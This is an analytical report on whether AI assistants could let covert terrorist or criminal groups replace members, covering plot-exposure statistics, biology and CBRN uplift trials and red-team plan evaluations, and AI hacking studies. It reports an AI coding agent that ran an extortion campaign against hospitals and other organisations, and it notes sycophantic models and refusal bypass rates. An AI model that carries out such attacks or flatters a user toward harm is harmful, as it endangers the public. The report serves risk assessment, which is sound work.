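An AI assistant could help a covert group even if its advice were no better than a human specialist's, because the group might no longer need the specialist. This argument assumes that people are a main source of exposure and that covert groups recruit some of them for what they know. It also assumes that an assistant can supply part of that knowledge and, unlike a human accomplice, would not confide in friends or seek a plea bargain. If all of these assumptions hold, a smaller group could keep its competence with less risk of exposure.

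### How plots come to light

Data on American extremists support the first premise, although the people who expose a plot are mostly not its members. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes between 1990 and 2021, including many that the police stopped. When the police foiled a plot to kill or injure at least four people, they had most often learned of it from members of the public (33%) or from informants and undercover agents (25%). Relatives and friends reported about 10% of these plots, and members of the group reported only about 4%.

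The 4% understates how often members expose group plots, because most mass-casualty crimes in the data were the work of people acting alone, who had no accomplice to turn them in. If half of the foiled plots had a single plotter, for example, members would have exposed about 8% of the rest. Groups also give informants more openings. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, counted 8.4 known preparatory acts per incident for groups and 2.5 for people who had no help. Many of the groups' acts were meetings, which the police could infiltrate.

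Smith and colleagues also found that group members lasted an average of 370 days from their first known preparation to their arrest, while lone actors lasted more than 1,900. A few very long careers, such as that of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, could inflate the lone actors' average, but they do not explain the whole difference. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that 80% of the lone actors lasted more than a year, compared with about half for groups.

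People who plan attacks alone still talk about them. Righetti cites Schuurman and colleagues, who found that 26% of lone attackers divulged specific intentions, and Hamm and Spaaij, who found some kind of leak in 76% of cases. Replacing every accomplice with an assistant would not reduce this source of exposure.

Jensen and colleagues also estimated what made violent plots succeed, counting a plot as successful if someone at least used a weapon. Each additional connection in a plotter's social network raised the odds of success by 26%, while recruiting for the plot lowered them by 82% and the presence of an informant lowered them by 93%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a plotter would need eleven or twelve extra connections to make up for one informant. Acting alone made no statistically significant difference.

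That last result is less of a problem for the premise than it seems, because the model holds informants and tips constant. Working alone would protect someone mainly by making informants and tips less likely, and the model leaves that effect out. The 26% similarly estimates what contacts are worth when they do not bring in an informant.

### What would the assistant replace?

Groups also recruit for reasons other than knowledge. The Gunpowder plotters wanted Fawkes for his expertise and Rookwood and Digby for their money. Jensen and colleagues note that people planning attacks on infrastructure often have to find co-offenders with special knowledge or skills. Most recent mass-casualty attackers, however, did little more than choose a target and get a weapon. Known attempts to acquire expertise appear in no more than about 35% of plots in any of the ten ideological categories in the data.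 The records probably miss some attempts, but many plots have no expert for an assistant to replace. The argument therefore applies mainly to difficult plans, including those that groups have so far avoided because they lacked a specialist.

The table below gives a rough judgement of what an assistant could take over. It draws partly on *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Byman and Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

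| What accomplices provide | Could an AI assistant supply it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Largely, where people have put it into words |
| Troubleshooting | Partly, depending on what the user notices and describes |
| Translation | Yes |
| Planning | Partly; it can organise information and suggest options, but this does not replace experience |
| Digital labour | Increasingly, when it works as an agent |
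| Physical labour | No, apart from some steps in automated laboratories |
| Money | Only indirectly, for example by making fraud easier |
| Access to places, materials or institutions | No |
| Loyalty | No, though it may encourage a user to persist |

The entries on money and loyalty need qualification. According to the CSIS brief, AI will probably make fraud more efficient, but terrorist groups are generally less capable than criminals who pursue only profit. The brief also describes chatbots that could act as mentors by validating grievances and encouraging commitment over long periods, which human recruiters have often done face to face. A chatbot might therefore keep someone motivated, but it cannot share the danger or vouch for a new recruit.

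One person often provides several of these things. Aum's senior scientists also drove the trucks, so if the cult had dropped a scientist, it would have needed another driver. An assistant makes a member unnecessary only if it and the remaining members can do everything that person did.

How well an AI assistant can replace a specialist also depends on who is left to use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports larger gains from AI on digital tasks than on physical ones. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may be able to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The head of Aum's biological programme, who had trained in a different specialty, would have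 been in this position. A group that dropped its only specialist might have nobody who could tell good advice from bad.

A human expert can also tell a leader that his plan is foolish. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in company exercises with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, AI helped experts work faster but confused novices. One reason was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Asahara had plenty of followers who told him what he wanted to hear, and a sycophantic assistant would have done the same. Both models predate spring 2026, and newer ones may be better at disagreeing.

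### How discreet would it have to be?

Using an assistant can still expose a group, for example if the provider notices and reports the conversations. Let a be the chance that this happens in a year. With the invented 2% risk for each member, the earlier formula becomes

risk in one year = 1 − 0.98^n × (1 − a)

Suppose, as an illustration, that a group of five replaces three members with an assistant. The five ran a combined risk of 9.6% a year. The remaining two run a lower risk if

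0.98^2 × (1 − a) > 0.98^5

Dividing both sides by 0.98^2 gives 1 − a > 0.98^3, so a must be below about 5.9%.

| Assistant's yearly exposure risk | Total yearly risk for two members and the assistant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 5.9% |
| 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 13.6% |

The assistant's break-even risk equals the combined risk of the three people who left, so it depends on who they were. It is 14.3% if they were outsiders with a 5% risk each, and about 1.5% if they were trusted relatives with a 0.5% risk each.

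The calculation also assumes that two people can finish in the same time as five. If they need two years instead of one, the risk from the assistant must be below about 1% a year for them to be safer than the five. If they need two and a half years, even an assistant that adds no risk leaves them no safer, because two people run the same risk over that time as five people do in one year. An assistant that supplies only knowledge may therefore be of little help to a group whose work is mostly manual. Smith and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and groups in how long planning took, but the lone actors may have chosen simpler plans.

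### The case for smaller groups

Fishman (2026), the former head of Facebook's work against terrorist and hate groups, is among those who expect small groups to gain. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, he argues that AI, together with advances in robotics and other fields, will let "ever-smaller groups of people" use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. He compares this to programming, where AI has helped strong engineers but has also let people with no training build software. He argues that making unskilled people capable matters as much as making skilled people better. He also thinks freely available models will often be good enough, because terrorists tend to accept less precision than armies do.

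If Fishman is right about autonomous weapons, AI would start to replace physical labour, which chatbots cannot replace, and the substitution argument would extend well beyond expertise. But his article, mostly written in late 2024, relies on reasoning and analogy and gives no example of a covert group that has shrunk because of AI. He also discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

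His experience does suggest caution about reading much into slow adoption. In 2007, he and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qa'ida was using social media so little. Three years later, al-Qa'ida and its associates were adopting it in earnest.

Byman and Subrahmanian agree that AI lets smaller groups and individuals do things that once took more people, expertise, time and money. But they think advanced operations still need trust, coordination, financing and real-world experience. The CSIS brief predicts only "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". This is a limited version of the substitution argument, in which an assistant takes over some tasks without replacing the organisation.

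The brief also predicts that AI will help the authorities, for instance by transcribing, translating and analysing phone calls. This could make replacing members with an assistant more attractive. If better surveillance raised each member's yearly risk from 2% to 3%, replacing three members would reduce the group's overall risk as long as the assistant's own risk stayed below 8.7%, compared with 5.9% before. But the same tools might help investigators search records of conversations with assistants, which would raise the assistant's risk too.

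Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries more about people who act alone. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause a plague probably has years of education, a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could give such a loner the expert's ability.

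Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people are able to carry out some attack and 100 want to. If ability and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, or fewer if they are negatively correlated. If AI gave everyone the ability, the number would rise to 100.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out such an attack may still not attempt it, because the work might take months and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Righetti roughly estimates that, of the would-be attackers who spent a month on such a project, 32% would continue for at least three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. AI could weaken this barrier by shortening the work. If an assistant cut a year's work to three months, about four times as many people would last long enough to finish.

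Amodei calls this protection "very flimsy", because motives change and ideologically committed terrorists can be patient. He would bet against attacks following as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries that across millions of people and several years, a major attack becomes a serious possibility.

Transformer points out that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. This fits Amodei's claim that people with the ability seldom have the motive, but it doesn't show what people with the motive would do if they gained the ability. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were still more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

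### From test results to risk

Righetti, a researcher at the Oxford-founded institute GovAI, offers a way to turn evidence about what AI can do into an estimate of harm. His framework covers attempts by "lone wolves", which he defines as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, to start an epidemic. It multiplies six factors:

number of people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

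Operational success covers the practical obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out, including the risk that the authorities notice.

Righetti then considers a future AI system that lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus in a laboratory and helps people draw up credible attack plans. Without further safeguards, he estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave similar median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

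In this scenario, the number of people who could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, mainly because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely to try. In his baseline, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt such an attack in a given year.

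This need not contradict Amodei's view that highly trained people are less likely to have the motive. Amodei is discussing the wish to kill, while Righetti is estimating how many people would choose this particular method. Someone who wants to kill many people may never consider a method that seems impossibly difficult. Righetti allows for AI to change this by doubling the rate of attempts among people without doctorates in the AI scenario.

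The framework is less useful for judging whether AI makes groups harder to discover, because a group of five that shrank to two would count as a "lone wolf" at either size. In Righetti's summary of his estimates, the operational percentages are also the same with and without AI, so the added risk comes from greater laboratory skill and more attempts.

AI assistance might lower the operational success rate among people who succeed in the laboratory. Righetti assumes a higher rate for these people because their laboratory success suggests unusual ability or determination. If an assistant had done much of the thinking, that success would be weaker evidence of either quality. The additional people who got that far might be more careless than those who would have managed without help.

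### The case for larger groups

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may help organised groups more than individuals. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still to lack expertise and the means to carry out physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. If this is right, AI may benefit larger groups more than smaller ones.

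Suppose each unit of work needs one unit of knowledge and one member's labour. A group with four members and two units of knowledge can complete two units of work, and a fifth member who brings no knowledge adds nothing. If an assistant raises the group's knowledge to five units, the four members can complete four units of work, and the same fifth member would add one more. The assistant therefore gives the group a reason to recruit a labourer, even though it has replaced an expert.

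A lone actor with the same assistant could complete only one unit. Aum resembled the larger group because it had money, buildings and devoted followers but lacked some of the knowledge it needed. An assistant would probably have helped Aum more than an isolated person without these resources, if Aum's leaders had listened to the advice.

Chan and colleagues offer this as a general judgement in a broad review and do not test it by comparing groups of different sizes. It is plausible for work that needs many people or a lot of equipment, but less convincing for digital work, where an AI agent can do the labour as well as supply the knowledge. AI could replace a group's translators and programmers while also making its drivers and technicians more useful. A group that recruited more drivers and technicians would still run a higher risk of exposure, so part of its gain in competence would come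 from accepting that risk.

Chan and colleagues also treat insiders as a separate danger, because they may be able to bypass checks on identity, authorisation and use. An insider already has the access an assistant cannot provide, and may need help with only a few gaps in expertise. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he needed no accomplices even without AI. A less experienced insider might have needed an accomplice, and an assistant could replace one person more easily than a whole laboratory team.

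Whether groups gain more than individuals also depends on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate of lone actors from 5% to 10% and that of groups from 20% to 40%. Both double their chances, but the groups' advantage grows from 15 to 30 percentage points. A plotter who stays alone to avoid discovery would then give up more competence than before.

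## Do AI tools help isolated beginners do biology?

The best evidence on whether an assistant can make up for a missing specialist comes from biology, where researchers have tested beginners working alone. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the AI users were no more likely to finish the main tasks, although they tended to get further before they stopped.

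### How the trial worked

None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. The laboratory held everything the participants needed, but they had to choose from a list that also included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

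Participants worked without help from other people. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. The internet group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The AI group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

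Three of the five tasks were the core of the work. The researchers decided in advance to judge the AI mainly by how many people completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measuring (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
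| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in the last row is one person: five internet users and four AI users completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of AI users would succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

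Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completion of the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). Since 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the second interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 4.5% to 15.5% with AI. AI may therefore have lowered participants' chances or more than doubled them, although the best estimate is a modest gain. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

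The result surprised many experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of internet users and 27% of AI users would complete the core tasks. A co-author of the trial wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the forecast implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the interval. The forecasters may have been roughly right about how much AI helps but underestimated how hard the work is for everyone. In that case, a better assistant could still make a large relative difference, but from a lower starting point than they expected.

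### Where the AI helped

AI users did better on intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. In the cell-growing task, AI users also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier on average.

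That task matters for the dispute over tacit knowledge because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells clean and see whether they are healthy. More than half of the internet group completed the task without a mentor, far more than the researchers had expected, and the AI group did even better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had doubted that a machine could learn to judge cells by eye. The trial does not settle this, because people who uploaded more images to the AI were no more successful.

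AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in analysis and the models often made mistakes. A simple theory of tacit knowledge would predict almost the reverse, since people can put this kind of analysis into words. The result may go out of date quickly, because a better model can correct an analytical mistake more easily than it can improve a beginner's manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such mistakes.

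No group in the trial had a mentor, so nobody knows how much of a mentor's advantage the AI replaced. For growing cells, the internet group succeeded 55.3% of the time and the AI group 68.8%, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. That difference would be about a third of a mentor's advantage if 95% of beginners would have succeeded with a mentor, and more than two thirds if only 75% would have.

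Differences between people may have mattered more than access to AI. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, only about 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks (12% × 18%). The actual figure was 6.6%, so success was concentrated in a few people. They may have been more skilful or just more persistent, since the figures count everyone who dropped out as a failure. A covert group that chose its beginners carefully might therefore do better than the averages suggest, with or without AI.

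### A pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable result for AI, but it had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

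Chance could easily produce this result. If the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The figures for the second attempt are inconsistent. The paper reports one more success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

The participants were not really isolated either, because experts helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of what a lone beginner could do, though it shows what sort of help beginners need. During preparations, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that also accepted video and audio. It often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A colleague who knew the machine would have spotted the mistake at once. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users found that its long answers slowed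 them down.

### Why do written tests show a larger gain?

AI made a much larger difference on problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the study, led by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 57 people were given eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Experts had done four of the sets using only the internet, and beginners with AI beat them on three.

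Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the beginners if they had longer. A ratio is also hard to interpret without a starting point. Someone who goes from 5% to 20% correct is four times as accurate but still gets most answers wrong. The choice of models does not explain the difference from the laboratory trial, because both studies used models of much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

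Written questions also leave out part of the work, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the AI and decide whether to believe the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. The AI users in their study seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think the AI was less helpful, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped them.

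Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, which is closer to what a mentor does than written instructions are. The internet group could watch these videos too, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Many people also used the AI badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so the beginners lost some of the benefit by ignoring good answers or asking poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practice might help, but heavy users of the AI did no better at growing cells than light users. This loss should matter less in work such as hacking, where an AI agent can do the task itself.

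Beginners' lack of manual skill explains less than it seems to. Suppose a task requires a piece of knowledge and a manual skill that 10% of beginners have. In one afternoon, 20% of internet users and 80% of AI users find the knowledge. If knowledge and skill are unrelated, 2% of internet users and 8% of AI users complete the task. Far fewer people succeed than on a written test, but AI users are still four times as likely to succeed.

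Over eight weeks, however, internet users have time to catch up. If 80% of them eventually find the knowledge, compared with 90% of AI users, then 8% of internet users and 9% of AI users complete the task, and the advantage of AI almost disappears. This would explain why the AI group began more tasks and finished one of them sooner without completing more of the core work. AI users also requested their first supplies earlier than internet users but were about as likely to request the right ones. A short test may therefore measure how much time AI saves rather than what people can do only with AI, which takes a long trial to measure.

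### Judging plans on paper

No laboratory trial could ask people to attempt a real attack, so some researchers ask them to write a plan and have experts judge it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, is the largest of these studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It describes 527 "red teams", meaning people who play the part of an attacker. Each team was a single person, so the study is about individuals rather than groups.

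Participants in the chemical and biological parts of the study had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They spent six hours planning an attack by a fictional lone attacker with a small budget. One group had a pre-release AI model from the start, and another had only public tools such as a search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

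Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Neither the biological nor the chemical plans met this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and after adding protections the developers found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Good scientific instruction evidently does not guarantee a good plan, since experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones.

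Some of the chemical plans improved in their practical, non-scientific parts when people revised them with AI. But they also had four more hours to work, and no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring a gain in new plans as well reduces the chance of mistaking extra time for a benefit of AI.

Scientists gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, while experts on terrorism, policing and military operations gave them 25%. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a database in which 23 of 89 known biological plots, or 26%, led to the use of an agent, though none caused 100 or more casualties. The true share may be lower, because plots abandoned early are less likely to become known.

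Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the open-weight model Beam, describes a smaller exercise with newer models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory production of a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked the plans and gave 17 of the 20 a score of zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users 6.6, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

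The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material help. The results do suggest that most beginners cannot produce a usable plan in an afternoon, even with a recent model. The one high score also matters, because a covert group needs only one member who can do the work. Refusals may have lowered Beam's scores. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%.

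In the same report, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly on a written test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where a score of 31% is already above the median expert's. Yet nine of the ten beginners who used Beam scored zero on their plans. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the planning task covered many stages, but using a model that outscores experts on a test clearly does not make someone an expert.

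### What has changed since 2025?

The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August, but had little time to use them because the trial ended on 22 August. The METR post notes that four leading models came out during the trial. It recommends running large trials about twice a year to check whether the results of quicker tests still hold. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading set of biology test questions. The author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

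The same post warns that trials like this might underestimate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn to use it and people may later build more convenient tools around the models. Hong and colleagues likewise say that their results may be a poor estimate of the worst case. This caution is reasonable, but the trial could also overestimate what people working in secret would achieve with AI. They may be less able than the trial's participants, most of whom were studying scientific subjects and attended nearly every session.

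AI companies began taking precautions before this evidence was available. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said its estimates of the potential harm were highly uncertain because historical and experimental data were lacking. A company's decision to add safeguards is therefore weak evidence that its model has been shown to help beginners.

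Anthropic has since gone further, judging in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. It judges that the model could not replace rare experts. The successor, released in November, comes in two versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public version has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the other.

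If Anthropic's judgement is right, current AI models can supply some of the knowledge a small group of amateurs would lack, but could not replace the person the group would probably find hardest to recruit. The judgement does not contradict the trials, because it concerns a newer model and includes no estimate of how many beginners would finish the work.

Outsiders still have little evidence on which to base a numerical estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common limits for AI companies from the expected harm of different attacks. They produced illustrative figures for hacking but found the public evidence on biology too thin to do the same.

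### What do the trials leave out about secrecy?

Participants in the Active Site trial resembled lone actors in one way: they could not ask anybody for help. The internet group's results are therefore a fair indication of what an isolated beginner could learn before AI, and the trial measures how much an assistant adds.

In most other ways, the participants had an easier time than a covert group would. They had a stocked laboratory, whereas Aum's members twice avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of leaving a trail. Hong and colleagues did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and they tested the stages separately rather than as a whole project. Participants could also fail safely and, unlike Aum, never had to stop work for fear of a raid.

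The trial was harder than real life in a few ways. It lasted eight weeks, and participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions. A patient plotter could take a year and choose a method that suited their skills. The completion rates therefore do not measure the chance that someone would succeed in secret.

The omissions also affect how useful AI is to a covert group. Hong and colleagues treat fewer attempts and earlier success as secondary results, but both matter more to people in hiding. Each attempt can involve waste, purchases or suspicious absences from work, and each extra week gives others more time to notice. Saving six days of an eight-week project would reduce exposure by about a tenth if the risk was the same every day and no other task held up the work. A plotter who avoided AI for fear that its provider was watching would get none of this benefit.

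Gupta and colleagues came closest to measuring exposure. Their operational experts estimated how likely security forces were to stop the attacker at each stage, and AI did not materially improve this rating for the biological plans. But the experts were judging what a person had written in a day, so they could not see whether that person would boast to a friend, buy something carelessly or panic. Since every scenario had a single attacker or smuggler, the ratings also cannot show whether using AI is safer than recruiting an accomplice.

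None of these studies, nor the earlier trials listed by Gupta and colleagues, compared one person using AI with a team without it. One of those earlier trials, a RAND exercise published in 2024, assigned 15 "cells" to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between cells with AI and cells without it. Such a comparison shows whether AI helps a group of a given size, but not whether a group can use AI to become smaller.

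The Active Site results at least allow a rough calculation of what an assistant would have to achieve. If one beginner with the internet has a 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks, the chance that at least one of n beginners working separately succeeds is 1 − 0.934^n.

| Beginners without AI | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain one person would need from AI to match them |
|---|---|---|
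| 1 | 6.6% | none |
| 2 | 12.8% | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 18.5% | 2.8 times |

The pooled estimate for the core tasks was a 1.32-fold gain, with an upper limit of 2.35. The AI of mid-2025 might therefore have replaced one extra beginner, but probably not two. A real team would be harder to match, because its members could divide the tasks and learn from one another's mistakes, and one of them might be an expert. But three people have more chances to give the plan away. If each person runs the invented 2% yearly risk, their combined risk is 5.9% a year, so a lone actor might accept a lower chance of success in return for being harder to find.

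A direct test would give the same harmless tasks to individuals with AI and to teams without it. Researchers would record how many succeeded and how often each had to buy something, ask an outsider a question or start again. They could also penalize contact with outsiders, for example by ending a team's attempt if an observer worked out what it was doing. The test would show whether AI reduces the contacts that expose a group as well as the time it needs.

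The trials also leave out people with some university training in biology, who Chan and colleagues suggest may gain more from AI than complete beginners. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on participants' ability to grow cells, but their participants had so little experience that we can infer almost nothing about graduates. Gupta and colleagues excluded more skilled people because they judged that such people could already plan an attack without AI. That reasoning is weak, since the head of Aum's biological programme was a trained scientist and still failed.

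## Can one person with AI do a hacking team's work?

In the biology trials, people had to carry out the AI's advice by hand, but most of a hacker's work is done on a computer, so an AI agent can do it itself. A hacker who would otherwise recruit a programmer, a translator and someone to sort stolen files might need none of them. Cybercrime is therefore the clearest test of whether AI can replace accomplices. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage*, an account of a suspected state-sponsored campaign in 2025, concludes that agents can now "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers".

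### From chatbots to agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a randomised trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half used AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots, and half had no AI.

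AI raised the completion rate for the easiest of three attacks by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they would have slowed the AI group's average, and the true gain in speed could be larger. Refusals made AI less helpful. Half of the AI users met at least one, and about one in five had to follow up three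 or more times.

A few months later, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. People using chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges in eight hours.

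Part of the improvement probably came from removing the person who passed instructions between the chatbot and the computer. But the agent also used newer models, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Nobody was trying to notice or stop the attack either, so the result is weak evidence of how often a beginner with an agent would get caught.

AISI's tests suggest that operators can now make up for some lack of skill by buying more computation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps. Giving a model ten times as much computation improved its performance by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the operator. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February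 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Newer models have since exceeded that projection.

Evidence from a hacking competition complicates the finding that novices gain most from AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes results from the company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many at the elite level, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Unlike RAND, the company did not assign AI at random, so the elite teams that used it may have been better to begin with. It is also possible that novices gain most on easy tasks and experts on hard ones, where experts can tell whether the agent is going wrong.

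### Individuals who used agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for targets, helped break into their networks, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

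The criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, but the agent also made tactical and strategic decisions itself. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the case showed that one person could now do what might have required a team. But he was describing what was possible "if you're a sophisticated actor", so the case is better evidence that AI can replace a skilled criminal's colleagues than that it can replace the criminal's skill.

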